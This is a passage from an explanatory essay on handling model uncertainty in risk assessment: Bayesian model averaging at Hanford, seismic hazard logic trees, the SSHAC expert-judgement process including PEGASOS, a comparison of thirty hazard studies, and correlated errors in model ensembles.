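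A weight of 98% is easy to mistake for a 98% chance that the model is right. The model with that weight severely underestimated the highest uranium concentrations, and the other three models' results looked similar. The study also reviewed 16 earlier applications of groundwater models and found that the most important errors were in the conceptual model in nine cases, in assumptions about future conditions in four and in the parameters in three. This record is a good reason to doubt that roughly seven years of measurements had nearly eliminated structure uncertainty at Hanford.

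For the 20 years to January 2025, the researchers considered two scenarios for the level of the river. One repeated the pattern of 1975 to 1994 and had a probability of 0.7. The other repeated the more variable pattern of 1955 to 1974 and had a probability of 0.3. These were judgements that no data could update, because the period they described had not happened yet. At one well near the river, the predicted uranium concentration at the end of the period was:

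| River scenario | Mean (micrograms per litre) | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| As in 1975–1994 | 24.4 | 8.7 |
| As in 1955–1974 | 18.3 | 24.8 |
| Weighted average | 22.6 | 21.3 |

The difference between the scenarios' means accounts for 37% of the total variance. Differences between the models account for almost none, but only because one model has nearly all the weight. The two models with uniform flow predicted much lower concentrations at the same well.

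The NRC study recommends including even the low-weight models in predictions, since future conditions may reveal differences between models that the past data did not show. It also answers the objection that an average of several models has no physical meaning when there is only one real aquifer, explaining that the calculation averages the models' predicted consequences and leaves each model's physics intact. That reply is sound, but it does not make the weights more reliable.

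### Weather forecasts

Nold and colleagues count a 2005 weather-forecasting application by Adrian Raftery and three co-authors among the successes of Bayesian model averaging, but weather forecasters can test their models far more often than safety analysts can.

How well two models can be told apart depends on how much data there is. Suppose one model gives a 30% chance of rain every day, another gives 40%, and it actually rains on 30% of days. If the days are independent, a typical year of observations shifts the odds by a factor of about 2,700 in favour of the first model. If model A is right, shifting the odds between A and B by the same factor would typically take about 12,000 demands on the safeguards.

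## Logic trees in earthquake hazard analysis

Earthquake specialists also have few chances to test their models. The designers of a nuclear plant may need to know the strength of shaking that occurs once in 10,000 years, but the first recordings of strong shaking date from the early 1930s, as Bommer (2022) notes in *Earthquake hazard and risk analysis for natural and induced seismicity*. Specialists can settle few modelling choices with so little data, so they keep the competing options in a logic tree and give each branch a weight. Kulkarni and colleagues proposed this use of logic trees in 1984, according to OpenQuake.

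### What the analysis computes

A hazard analysis estimates how often per year the shaking at a site will exceed each level. It combines two models. The earthquake source model gives the locations, magnitudes and yearly rates of possible earthquakes. The ground-motion model gives the shaking that an earthquake of a given magnitude causes at a given distance, as a typical value with some scatter around it.

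For each possible earthquake, the analyst multiplies its yearly rate νᵢ by the probability that it shakes the site harder than a chosen level a, then adds up the results:

λ(a) = Σᵢ νᵢ × P(shaking > a | earthquake i)

Suppose a fault produces an earthquake of about magnitude 6 once in 100 years and one of about magnitude 7 once in 1,000 years. The smaller earthquake has a 5% chance of shaking the site at more than 0.2 g (a fifth of the acceleration of gravity), and the larger has a 30% chance. The yearly rate of shaking above 0.2 g is then 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0008, or once in 1,250 years. Planning only for the larger earthquakes would miss more than half of this hazard, because the smaller ones are ten times as frequent.

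Repeating the calculation for other levels of shaking gives a hazard curve. Engineers choose a frequency and read from the curve the level of shaking to design for. Bommer gives typical frequencies as once in 475 to 2,475 years for ordinary buildings and once in 10,000 to 100,000 years for nuclear plants.

### Building a small tree

The curve already includes the randomness of earthquakes. The logic tree adds the analysts' uncertainty about which models to use. Suppose they have two source models, three ground-motion models and three values for the largest magnitude the fault can produce. Each combination is a complete model, so there are 2 × 3 × 3 = 18. For simplicity, let each option multiply the rate of shaking above 0.2 g by a fixed factor:

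| Choice | Options | Weights | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | First, second | 0.6, 0.4 | 1, 1.5 |
| Ground-motion model | Low, middle, high | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.5, 1, 2 |
| Largest magnitude | 7.2, 7.5, 7.8 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.9, 1, 1.2 |

The weight of a complete model is the product of the weights along its path. The first source model, the middle ground-motion model and a largest magnitude of 7.5 have a combined weight of 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.144 and give the rate of 0.0008 calculated above. Across all 18 paths, the rate ranges from 0.00036 to 0.0029, and the weighted mean is 0.0011. Repeating the calculation at every level of shaking produces 18 hazard curves, from which analysts calculate a mean curve and percentiles.

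Bommer reports that in trees with many branches, the results are generally far more sensitive to the options on the branches than to their weights. Large trees also take a lot of computing. OpenQuake's manual recommends running every path only if there are at most a few tens of them. For larger trees, OpenQuake can draw paths at random, picking each branch with a probability equal to its weight.

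### Finding the choices that matter

To find out how much a choice matters, analysts fix it at each of its options in turn and average over everything else. In the small tree, this gives:

| Choice | Lowest mean rate | Highest mean rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-motion model | 0.00049 | 0.0020 | 4.0 |
| Source model | 0.00094 | 0.0014 | 1.5 |
| Largest magnitude | 0.00099 | 0.0013 | 1.3 |

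A tornado diagram shows these ranges as horizontal bars, with the widest at the top. In this case, better evidence about ground motion would be more useful than better evidence about the largest magnitude.

Powers, Shome and Petersen (2017), in *Deaggregation of Uncertainty in Seismic Hazard*, applied the method to California. Their source model was the third Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast, or UCERF3. Its tree had seven choices with more than one option, and the ground-motion tree added two more:

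| Choice | Options | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the faults | 2 | 0.5 each |
| Slip rates of the faults | 4 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Link between rupture size and magnitude | 5 | 0.2 each |
| How slip varies along a rupture | 2 | 0.5 each |
| Earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more per year | 6.5, 7.9, 9.6 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 |
| Largest magnitude away from known faults | 7.3, 7.6, 7.9 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 |
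| Smoothing of past earthquake locations | 2 | 0.5 each |
| Ground-motion model | 5 | Equal for four, lower for one |
| Extra ground-motion uncertainty | 3 | 0.185, 0.63, 0.185 |

The first seven choices make 1,440 source models, and the last two bring the total to 21,600. The weights came from judgement. For example, two of the slip-rate models initially had a weight of 0.2 each. One gave some alarmingly high rates, so the UCERF3 group cut its weight to 0.1 and raised the other's to 0.3.

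Powers and colleagues ran all 21,600 paths and compared tornado diagrams for 40 sites. Slip rates (how fast the two sides of a fault move past each other) and ground-motion models had the most influence overall. The variation of slip along a rupture and the maximum magnitude of earthquakes away from known faults had little influence. Rankings also depend on the site, and in downtown Los Angeles the extra ground-motion uncertainty ranked first and the smoothing of past earthquake locations second. The uncertainty was much larger than the typical change between editions of the US national hazard model, although the US Geological Survey usually publishes only the mean curves.

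OpenSHA's *NSHM23 Hazard Maps* give similar comparisons for the earthquake-source part of a newer national model. For strong shaking with a 2% chance of occurring in 50 years, switching between options for the regional earthquake rate changes the mean hazard by 20% on average. Switching between slip-rate models changes it by 12%, and changing the treatment of data on prehistoric earthquakes changes it by less than 1%. Much of the 12% comes from one of the five slip-rate models, whose map differs from the overall mean by 21% on average, while the other four differ by 3% to 8%. A choice can therefore rank high because of a single outlying model, and it makes sense to check that model before collecting more data on every fault.

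A tornado diagram can rank only the choices in the tree. UCERF2, the previous California model, left out ruptures that jump from one fault to another because, according to *Handling Uncertainty in Models of Seismic and Postseismic Hazards*, scientists did not understand them well enough to represent them formally. Powers and colleagues say this omission is one reason the model predicted too many earthquakes of magnitude 6.5 to 7. Comparing UCERF2's own branches could not have measured the effect of this omission. In *Physics-Based Seismic Hazard and Risk Assessment*, Zaccagnino and Sornette (2026) argue more generally that logic trees assume the available models adequately represent the physics of faults. They propose measuring how far the models as a group are from physical and observational constraints.

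### Pinching

Even a tree with several good models can understate uncertainty where their predictions cross, a problem specialists call pinching. Suppose one ground-motion model predicts 0.30 g at 10 km from an earthquake and 0.02 g at 100 km, while another predicts 0.20 g and 0.04 g. At some distance in between, say 30 km, both predict 0.10 g. The tree then shows no uncertainty about the typical shaking at 30 km, although nobody knows more about the shaking there than at other distances.

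In a study for major infrastructure in North America, Bommer found a logic tree whose three published ground-motion models gave almost exactly the same prediction at several combinations of magnitude and distance. Adding more published models does not necessarily widen the range of predictions, because many are based on the same recordings and give similar results. The five ground-motion models in the California tree, for instance, all use one database.

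In *Methods for assessing the epistemic uncertainty captured in ground-motion models* (2022), Aldama-Bustos, Douglas and colleagues checked for pinching in the hazard study for Sizewell C, a new nuclear plant in England, partly because the study's reviewers had asked about it. The logic tree combined five published models with three values for how strongly the local rock damps rapid shaking, giving 15 predictions for each magnitude and distance. They calculated the standard deviation of the natural logarithms of these predictions. They considered a spread below about 0.2, or roughly 20%, too narrow, because models for regions with much better data than Britain differ by about that much.

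The spread fell below 0.2 for a few combinations of magnitude and distance, such as around magnitude 4.5 at 8 km for one type of shaking. But the hazard at Sizewell comes from many such combinations, and the estimated spread in the final results stayed above 0.2. This narrowing would matter more at a site where one fault at one distance dominates the hazard.

Aldama-Bustos and colleagues also warn against treating every narrow band as an error. Most of the other sets of models they examined had a similar band, perhaps because good recordings are more plentiful there or because the shaking really varies less. The minimum of 0.2 is a judgement too. Bommer points out that the models it is based on tend to agree more at large magnitudes, where data are scarcest.

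### Choices that belong together

Multiplying weights along a path is correct only if each weight takes account of the earlier choices on that path. Analysts often use the same weights at a node whatever came before, which treats the choices as independent. The standard formula for earthquake rates shows how badly this can go wrong:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

Here N is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more, and analysts estimate a and b together from the same records. Suppose the records show one earthquake of magnitude 5 or more every ten years. Two pairs of values fit, a = 3 with b = 0.8 and a = 4 with b = 1. Putting a and b on separate nodes adds two combinations that do not fit:

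| a | b | Magnitude 5 or more, per year | Magnitude 7 or more, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

With equal weights, the two valid pairs give a mean rate of 0.0018 for the large earthquakes. Including all four combinations raises the mean to 0.0072, about four times as high, and raises the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest from 2.5 to 250. According to Bommer, some early studies for British nuclear sites separated a and b in this way. The remedy is to keep each pair on a single branch, ideally with its own maximum magnitude, and to check that no path predicts earthquakes that the records should contain but do not.

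Ignoring a link can also make the estimate too low. In the two safeguards example, model A (independent failures) has a weight of 0.8 and model B (a shared cause) has 0.2. A second node could set each safeguard's failure probability at 0.01 with weight 0.8 or 0.03 with weight 0.2. If the choices at the two nodes are independent, the mean probability that both safeguards fail is 0.00049. But a careless maintenance crew could be responsible for both the higher failure rate and the shared cause. If the two always occur together, the mean is 0.00068, about 40% higher.

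Powers and colleagues acknowledge that their California analysis may have a problem of this kind. Each path applies a single slip-rate model to every fault in the state, so no path combines rates from different models. They were developing a path-sampling method that allows for correlations between branches.

### When more uncertainty lowers the hazard

Soft soil amplifies shaking most at a certain period, the time one back-and-forth movement takes. A building that sways at the same period is especially at risk. The period depends on the soil's stiffness, which engineers may know only roughly. In *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in Site Effects in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Ulmer, Rodriguez-Marek and Green studied a common method that uses a best estimate of the stiffness with a weight of 0.4, and a lower and a higher estimate with weights of 0.3 each. Each estimate produces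 an amplification curve that peaks at a different period, and the method averages the logarithms of the curves.

Knowing less about the soil can lower the predicted shaking. Suppose soil amplifies shaking fourfold at its peak and 1.5 times at other periods. If the three estimates of stiffness are close, all three peaks may include the building's period, and the average amplification there is 4. If the estimates are further apart, only the best estimate's peak may include that period, and the average falls to 2.2.

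Ulmer and colleagues found this effect at a real site in the eastern United States. They compared two levels of uncertainty about the soil's stiffness and calculated the shaking, in g, that the site would exceed once in 2,000 years on average. They also tested a remedy, an extra branch that follows the highest of the individual curves at each period:

| Period (seconds) | Usual method, less uncertainty | Usual method, more uncertainty | Extra branch, less uncertainty | Extra branch, more uncertainty |
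|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.284 | 0.216 | 0.353 | 0.393 |
| 0.6 | 0.204 | 0.181 | 0.318 | 0.317 |
| 1.0 | 0.096 | 0.099 | 0.124 | 0.193 |
| 2.0 | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.022 | 0.031 |

Greater uncertainty lowers the usual result by 24% at 0.4 seconds, close to the soil's likely peak, but raises it at 2 seconds, far from the peak.

Ulmer and colleagues accept that the smoothing is appropriate if the weights are probabilities, since nobody knows exactly where the peak is, but they object to its practical effects. A developer who pays for better soil measurements may face a higher design requirement as a result, which discourages measurement. The chance that a building collapses also does not rise in proportion to the shaking, so using average shaking can underestimate the risk of collapse.

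The extra branch mostly restores the incentive to measure, but it doesn't describe any possible soil, because one site cannot have its peak at every candidate period. It works more like a safety margin than an alternative model. Where the budget allows, it is better to keep the soil branches separate, calculate the risk of collapse for each, and average the results only at the end.

### One scaled reference model

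Many specialists now make the ground-motion branches of the tree by scaling one reference model, called the backbone, up and down, instead of using a different published model for each branch. With factors of 0.7, 1 and 1.4, for example, a reference prediction of 0.10 g becomes 0.07, 0.10 and 0.14 g. The branches never cross, so the range between them cannot shrink to nothing, and the weights show how probable the analysts consider each level of shaking. Analysts can also make the range wider than that of the published models, which Bommer says is necessary even in California, where recordings are abundant.

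More elaborate versions adjust the reference model for physical differences between the region it came from and the region of the site. In *Construction of a Ground-Motion Logic Tree through Host-to-Target Region Adjustments*, Boore, Youngs and colleagues (2022) give each adjustment its own node, such as one for how quickly waves lose energy as they travel. They write that the older approach is "rapidly being abandoned" for single sites. Bommer, a co-author, thinks it would now be hard to justify.

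The main drawback is that every branch has the same shape as the reference model. Suppose the reference predicts 0.30 g at 10 km and 0.02 g at 100 km, but the true values are 0.20 g and 0.04 g, as in the second of the two models that crossed. Scaling by 0.7 gives almost the right value at 10 km but only 0.014 g at 100 km. Even the highest branch gives only 0.028 g at 100 km, so the true value lies outside the tree's range. A tree that contained both published models would have included it. Scaling that varies with distance can solve the problem, but only if the analysts suspect that the shape is wrong.

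Constant scaling can also overstate uncertainty where the data are good, as Aldama-Bustos and colleagues note. Someone also has to choose the reference model and the size of the factors. *The Interface Between Empirical and Simulation-Based Ground-Motion Models* counts this as a drawback but adds that choosing and weighting published models takes just as much judgement. The Sizewell team built a simple backbone model to check the shaking predicted by its 15-branch tree, but not to calculate the hazard. The 16th, 50th and 84th percentiles of the two models' predictions generally agreed well, though they differed at distances of about 100 km. The backbone model did not have the tree's narrow bands.

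The approach is harder to extend to source models. A ground-motion model predicts one quantity for each earthquake, which analysts can scale, but a source model describes where earthquakes happen, how often and how large they are. Bommer considers a backbone feasible for the rates once the map of source zones is fixed. But alternative maps overlap, and he challenges researchers to find a way to display everything that a tree of such maps implies.

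## How the SSHAC process organises expert judgement

The branches and weights of a logic tree are expert judgements, so the result depends on which experts the analysts choose, how they question them and how they combine the answers. This became obvious in 1989, when two American programmes published separate assessments of earthquake hazard at nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory assessed 69 sites for the NRC, and EPRI assessed most of the same sites. At most of the sites they shared, the median hazard curves were fairly close, but Livermore's mean curves were much higher.

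*Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) explains that the Livermore and EPRI programmes had organised their experts differently. Livermore questioned its experts one by one and then combined their answers. EPRI grouped geoscientists into teams to describe the earthquake sources, while its own analysts weighted the ground-motion models.

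### The same median with a different mean

Allin Cornell, the engineer who introduced probabilistic hazard analysis in 1968, compared the two studies in 1992. According to *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* (Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, 2026), he found that Livermore's means were higher because its experts stated much wider uncertainty.

Suppose two studies agree that the median frequency of some level of shaking is once in 100,000 years. Each gives the frequency a lognormal distribution, but the standard deviation of its logarithm is 1 in the first study and 2 in the second:

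| | Median, per 100,000 years | 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower uncertainty | 1 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| Wider uncertainty | 1 | 27 | 7.4 |

The second mean is 4.5 times the first, although the two studies have the same central estimate. High frequencies raise a mean far more than low ones reduce it, so experts who report more uncertainty produce a higher mean hazard. As an interim remedy, Cornell multiplied the median by a mean-to-median ratio from studies with better-supported uncertainty. This makes the two means agree, but it does not establish how wide the uncertainty at a given site should be.

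### Roles and levels

In 1993 the NRC, the US Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), whose seven members included Cornell and Apostolakis. Its 1997 report, by Budnitz and colleagues, concluded that hazard studies differ mainly because of their procedures rather than their science. The evidence for this was incomplete, because nobody had fully explained the gap between the Livermore and EPRI results and the committee decided not to investigate it in detail. But the committee did find that in earlier projects, often no single person or team was responsible for the combined result, the experts had too little time to challenge one another, and the analysts had decided in advance to weight every expert equally.

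The SSHAC process first separates the roles that experts play. A proponent argues for a particular model, often one they developed. An evaluator judges how credible each model is, including rivals to their own. An integrator combines these evaluations into a single weighted set of models and takes responsibility for it. Resource experts supply specific knowledge, such as a map of a nearby fault, and peer reviewers check both the science and the procedure. One person can take several roles in a project but must be clear about which one applies at any time.

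The committee also defined four levels of study:

| Level | Who evaluates the models | How they learn about them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One analyst or a small team | Published work and their own experience |
| 2 | One analyst or a small team | They also contact proponents and resource experts |
| 3 | One team | They also bring these experts together in workshops |
| 4 | Several experts or teams, whose evaluations a facilitator combines | Workshops and interviews with the facilitator |

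A project can use different levels for different questions. Budnitz and colleagues give the example of a large bridge in Illinois, where one geologist thinks traces of ancient earthquakes show a major shock every 250 to 500 years. At Level 1, the analyst would read the published work on those traces. At Level 2, the analyst would also ask the geologist how certain the dates and magnitudes are, and ask other specialists whether they agree. If the ancient earthquakes were critical to the decision, the project could hold a Level 3 workshop on them and treat everything else at Level 1.

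Higher levels require more people and cost more, and Budnitz and colleagues thought that the most important projects could justify a million dollars or more. Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2009) write in *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* that the multiple evaluators in a Level 4 study give more confidence that the study has covered the range of expert opinion, but do not necessarily produce a better estimate than a single Level 3 team.

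Level 3 has become the usual choice for American nuclear plants. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the NRC asked every operating plant to reassess its earthquake hazard, and the owners used Level 3 studies. The NRC's 2018 guidance describes three workshops for such a study. In the first, the team and outside specialists identify the important questions and the available data. In the second, proponents of competing models defend them in front of the team. The team then builds a preliminary logic tree and calculates the hazard. In the third workshop, the team learns which branches matter most, and the peer reviewers challenge its reasons for including, excluding and weighting models. The team revises the tree before the final calculation, and the reviewers state in a closing letter whether they accept the study.

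### What the experts are supposed to represent

Budnitz and colleagues wanted studies at every level to represent the "center, body, and range" of interpretations in the informed technical community. The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range extends to the limits of what is credible. "Informed" means that the distribution should be the one all specialists in the field would produce if they had the same data and discussions as the people in the project.

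No such community exists, since most specialists never take part. In 2012 the NRC published more practical guidelines, which changed the aim to capturing the center, body and range of "technically defensible interpretations". The NRC kept this wording in 2018 and explained its consequences. The team must consider every relevant model that specialists have proposed, but it should drop any it finds indefensible rather than keep them at a low weight to appear inclusive. It can also build new models, because the published ones may cover too narrow a range.

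The change is partly one of emphasis, as the 1997 committee also wanted only interpretations with technical support. But under the later wording, the integrator judges the models themselves instead of estimating how opinion is distributed among specialists, and so can reject a popular model with poor evidence or keep a good model with few supporters. This is closer to what a risk assessment needs, though it gives more power to the small team that decides what counts as defensible.

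Neither aim has a test that shows whether a study has met it. Hanks and colleagues reported that twelve years of experience had produced no agreed measure of success for the 1997 aim, and the NRC states in its 2018 guidance that no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the defensible range. Confidence in the result therefore depends on how well the team followed the procedure and on the reviewers' endorsement.

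### Why the experts interact

Budnitz and colleagues preferred group discussion to the simpler method of questioning the experts separately and averaging their answers, because a mechanical average gives full weight to misunderstandings and to opinions that their holders cannot defend. They accepted that separate questioning keeps the experts independent, while in a group one forceful person can sway the others and an apparent consensus may only reflect negotiation.

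One of their examples is an expert in an earlier study who was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the highest level on the scale of observed damage, would occur throughout the northwestern United States. In a panel of five, equal weighting gives that opinion 20% of the total weight. If only one specialist in 100 would share it, a weight of 1% would represent the community better.

In the two safeguards example, suppose four of five experts give model B (a shared cause) a weight of 0.2, while the fifth is certain that B is right. Averaging the five equally raises B's weight to 0.36 and the combined risk from 0.00028 to 0.00042. If the fifth expert gets a weight of only 1%, the risk is 0.00029. But the fifth expert may have seen the maintenance crew make the same mistake on both safeguards, and the other four may not know about it. The experts can distinguish this case from stubbornness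 by discussing the evidence, but not by averaging their weights. If the evidence is good, the other four should give B more weight.

Discussion can also show that a disagreement is narrower than it looks. Budnitz and colleagues describe two experts who give different distributions for the same quantity because they disagree about whether one piece of evidence applies. An integrator who knows this may conclude that the evidence is irrelevant to very low values but cannot be dismissed for moderate ones, and can draw a combined distribution to match. Averaging the two distributions would ignore the reason they differ.

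The experts do not have to agree on a single model. In the committee's trial workshops on ground motion, experts chose different models when they could use only one, but weighted the full set in very similar ways. In a Level 4 study, the facilitator first asks the experts for their own estimates and uncertainty, then for their view of what the whole informed community would say. The facilitator aims to weight the experts equally at the end, which is reasonable only if they have all seen the same evidence, are about equally competent and represent the wider field. The workshops are meant to meet the first condition, and careful selection of the panel is meant to meet the other two.

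After months of interaction, five experts no longer provide five independent opinions, and experts with a common background may share errors that no discussion reveals. The NRC's 2018 guidance addresses a related danger, anchoring, which is the tendency to stay too close to an initial number. It advises teams to present early hazard results only as ratios to a base case, so that nobody starts aiming for a particular level of shaking. It also advises them not to write up preliminary models in detail, since people are reluctant to change a draft they have put work into.

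### PEGASOS

The first Level 4 study outside the United States was PEGASOS, which assessed four Swiss nuclear plants between 2000 and 2004. The Swiss regulator had required the plants' owners to use Level 4. Hanks and colleagues describe three panels with 21 evaluators in all. Four teams of three people assessed the earthquake sources, five individuals assessed the ground motion in rock, and four assessed how the soil at each site would change it. All the evaluators came from Europe, but the facilitators came from the United States because nobody in Europe had comparable experience.

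The PEGASOS results had a wide range. Douglas, Ulrich and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of the Ranges of Uncertainty Captured in Different Seismic-Hazard Studies*, compared them with those of SHARE, a less intensive study of all of Europe, at the same four sites. The PEGASOS percentiles were further apart, and its means were well above its medians, whereas SHARE's means and medians were generally close together. Douglas and colleagues point out that Level 3 and 4 studies often include more extreme branches, which strongly influence the mean. A gap between mean and median had also made Livermore's results so contentious, but the PEGASOS experts, unlike Livermore's, had discussed their differences at length.

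In *Problems in the application of the SSHAC probability method* (Klügel, 2005), Jens-Uwe Klügel, a risk analyst at the Gösgen plant, argued that PEGASOS overstated the hazard because of how the method treated expert opinion and uncertainty. Ten specialists replied in *Evaluating hazard results for Switzerland and how not to do it* (Musson, Toro and colleagues, 2005) that Klügel's supposed tests of the results were only further hazard calculations, with questionable assumptions of their own. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since a higher hazard can mean expensive work for a plant's owner, and several of the specialists had worked on PEGASOS.

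The reply identifies a real difficulty. A second calculation can show that two sets of assumptions give different results, but only observations can show which set is closer to the truth, and observations of rare shaking are scarce. As in the two safeguards example, a record without the rare event does little to separate rival models. Weaker, more frequent shaking provides more data, but a model can predict it correctly and still be wrong about the extremes. The defenders of PEGASOS face the same difficulty, because a careful procedure does not make up for missing observations.

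In November 2004, specialists at a review meeting in Baden, Switzerland, listed issues that needed more work, including the earthquake sources, the ground-motion models, the treatment of variability in ground motion and the basic method. The Swiss campaign document *PEGASOS Unendliche Geschichte* (energisch.ch, 2013) quotes this list from a paper on the follow-up project. The owners then paid for that follow-up, the PEGASOS Refinement Project. According to Renault (2014), in *Approach and challenges for the seismic hazard assessment of nuclear power plants*, the project aimed to reduce the uncertainty by collecting more data and using newer science, especially in ground-motion modelling. It also followed the Level 4 procedure. The work took many years, and the Swiss regulator did not set the new hazard levels until May 2016.

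### Thirty studies compared

Aldama-Bustos and Douglas tested whether the SSHAC level affects how much uncertainty a study reports. They collected 30 studies of individual sites, all but one for nuclear facilities. Sixteen did not follow the SSHAC guidelines. Of the other 14, one was at Level 1, three at Level 2, seven at Level 3 and three at Level 4. They compared the studies on peak ground acceleration and on the response of structures that sway with periods of 0.2 and 1 second, for levels of shaking expected from once in 475 years to once in 100,000 years.

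They measured the uncertainty in four ways. To see how the measures relate, suppose the possible values of the shaking at a given frequency follow a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose too that the frequency falls to a quarter when the shaking doubles, which corresponds to a slope k of 2:

| Measure | Calculation | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| σ_haz | Standard deviation of a lognormal distribution fitted to the study's percentiles | 0.5 |
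| Unc | 100 × log₁₀(84th percentile ÷ 16th percentile) | 43 |
| R | Shaking on the mean hazard curve ÷ shaking on the median curve | 1.28 |
| σ_μ | √(2 ln R ÷ k) | 0.5 |

In the 30 studies, σ_haz and Unc were almost perfectly correlated. R was a poorer measure because a few extreme branches can raise the mean without widening most of the distribution. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas therefore relied mainly on σ_haz.

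They found no clear relationship between the SSHAC level and the width of the uncertainty. Most studies had a σ_haz between 0.3 and 0.6. Level 3 studies had a slightly higher average than non-SSHAC studies and somewhat less scatter, particularly for the 1-second period. This difference may not come from the SSHAC procedure. Level 3 teams often scale a single reference ground-motion model, which tends to give less scattered results at long periods, and two unusual studies account for much of the scatter in the non-SSHAC group.

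The exceptions show how far individual studies can depart from the usual range. These values are for shaking with a frequency of once in 10,000 years:

| Study | Shaking measure | σ_haz | 84th percentile ÷ 16th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most studies | All three | 0.3 to 0.6 | 1.8 to 3.3 |
| Vogtle, US (Livermore, 1994) | Peak acceleration | 0.9 | 6 |
| Vogtle, US (Livermore, 1994) | 0.2 and 1 second | 1.2 | 11 |
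| Krško, Slovenia (2005) | Peak acceleration | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Yucca Mountain, US (preliminary, 1996) | 1 second | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Yucca Mountain, US (Level 4, 2001) | 1 second | 0.5 | 2.7 |

The Vogtle study, part of a revision of Livermore's original work, has about twice the average spread. The preliminary Yucca Mountain study had the reverse problem of a narrow range. The Level 4 study there more than doubled σ_haz, probably because its experts had considered the uncertainty more thoroughly. At most of the other sites with more than one study, the later study had a narrower range, as one would expect if the new data were useful.

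The SSHAC procedure may still make a difference despite the lack of an overall effect. Nuclear regulators also set strict requirements for studies outside the SSHAC system, and some of those studies borrowed parts of the procedure. The comparison is therefore between studies that followed the guidelines formally and studies that may have followed them in part. The levels were also not assigned at random, and owners may choose a higher level for a site because its hazard is harder to assess. Sites in stable regions, where earthquakes are rare and data are scarce, generally had wider uncertainty than sites in active regions.

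Two studies can also have a similar spread even though their analysts differ in how much they know. A panel that reviewed the SSHAC guidelines made this point in the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*. Analysts can represent earthquakes in a poorly understood region as random events within a zone, or as events on faults whose number and position are uncertain. The mean hazard may be about the same either way, but much more of the uncertainty counts as lack of knowledge in the second approach, so the percentiles are further apart. The choice of model can therefore change σ_haz without any change in what the analysts know.

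The comparison measures consistency, not accuracy. A study can have an ordinary σ_haz of 0.5 even if the true shaking at the site lies outside its range. The average spread hardly changes between shaking expected once in 475 years and shaking expected once in 100,000, although Aldama-Bustos and Douglas expected it to grow for rarer events. This is some reason for concern, because experts may be underestimating their uncertainty about the extremes. But there may also be a good explanation, such as better-understood earthquakes dominating the rarest shaking at some sites.

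Aldama-Bustos and Douglas recommend that every study report its total uncertainty, and offer their results as a benchmark. A team whose σ_haz comes out at 0.1 or 1.2 would have good reason to look for a missing branch or an indefensible one. But they warn that the benchmark could become an anchor. If teams adjust their weights until they get about 0.5, later studies will agree more closely even though nobody knows more about the earthquakes.

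## When models share assumptions

Analysts can also agree because they have used the same code, data or ideas, but such agreement is weak evidence that they are right. In the two safeguards example, model A (independent failures) has a weight of 0.8 and model B (a shared cause) has a weight of 0.2. Suppose ten teams inspect the plant, each with a 50% chance of finding a shared cause if it exists, and none finds one. If the teams search independently, all ten would miss an existing shared cause only one time in 1,024, so model B's weight falls to about 0.0002. If they all use the same checklist, they either all find it or all miss it, so ten inspections provide no more evidence than one. Model B's weight then falls only to 0.11, and the combined risk is 0.0002, compared with 0.0001 when the searches are independent.

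### The effective number of models

A set of models run on the same question is called an ensemble. Suppose that an ensemble has n equally good models. Their errors average zero over many questions and have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation r. The variance of the error in the ensemble's average is then

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

For m independent models it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent models that would do as well as the n correlated ones:

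effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Twenty models at r = 0.3 count as 20/6.7, or about three. The table gives other cases:

| Correlation of errors | 5 models | 20 models | 100 models | Upper limit (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The limit exists because each model's error combines a part shared by all the models, with variance rσ², and a part specific to that model, with variance (1 − r)σ². Averaging cancels the specific parts but not the shared one.

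The common part also doesn't show up in the spread of the results, because it shifts every model's result in the same direction. An analyst who treats twenty models as independent would divide the standard deviation of their results by √20 to get the standard error of the average. At r = 0.3, this standard error is about a third of what it should be. The analyst needs questions with known answers to estimate r.

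### Ancestry, outputs and errors

Climate modelers have studied this problem longer than most other specialists. *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) reviews several definitions of dependence, which fall into three groups.

**Shared ancestry** means that models have code, components or developers in common. Analysts can look for it before seeing any results. But documentation is often poor, and it can be hard to decide whether two versions of a component are the same. Abramowitz and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Julien Boé, which found that sharing even one component, such as the ocean model, made the results of two climate models measurably closer.

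**Similar outputs** are easier to measure, for example as the average difference between two models' temperature maps. But two models can produce the same map for different reasons, or similar maps because both are accurate.

Two models have **correlated errors** when they tend to depart from observations in the same direction. The formula includes this kind of dependence, which matters most for an average.

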